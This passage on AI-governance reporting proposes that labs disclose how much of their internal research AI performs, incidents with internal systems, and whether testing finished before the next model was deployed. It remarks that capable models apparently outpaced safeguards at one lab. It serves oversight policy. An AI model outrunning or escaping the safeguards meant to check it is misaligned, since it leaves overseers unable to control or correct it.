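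Outsiders are unlikely to see this as it happens. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Jack Clark of Anthropic compares the world to a driver whose car has an accelerator but no brake and no good instruments. Chan and colleagues found that existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover the use of AI for research inside companies or don't specify what to measure. They suggest standard reports to governments and independent auditors on how much research AI does, how quickly AI is becoming more efficient, and any incidents involving internal systems.

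Companies could also report when they finished testing each system and when they began using the next one. If testing finished too late twice in a row and the company didn't slow down, researchers should stop relying on continuity, even if every test score was on trend. OpenAI's pauses suggest that its most capable models were already getting ahead of its safeguards. Pausing gives its researchers time to catch up, but they will lose that time if the company resumes before the new safeguards work.
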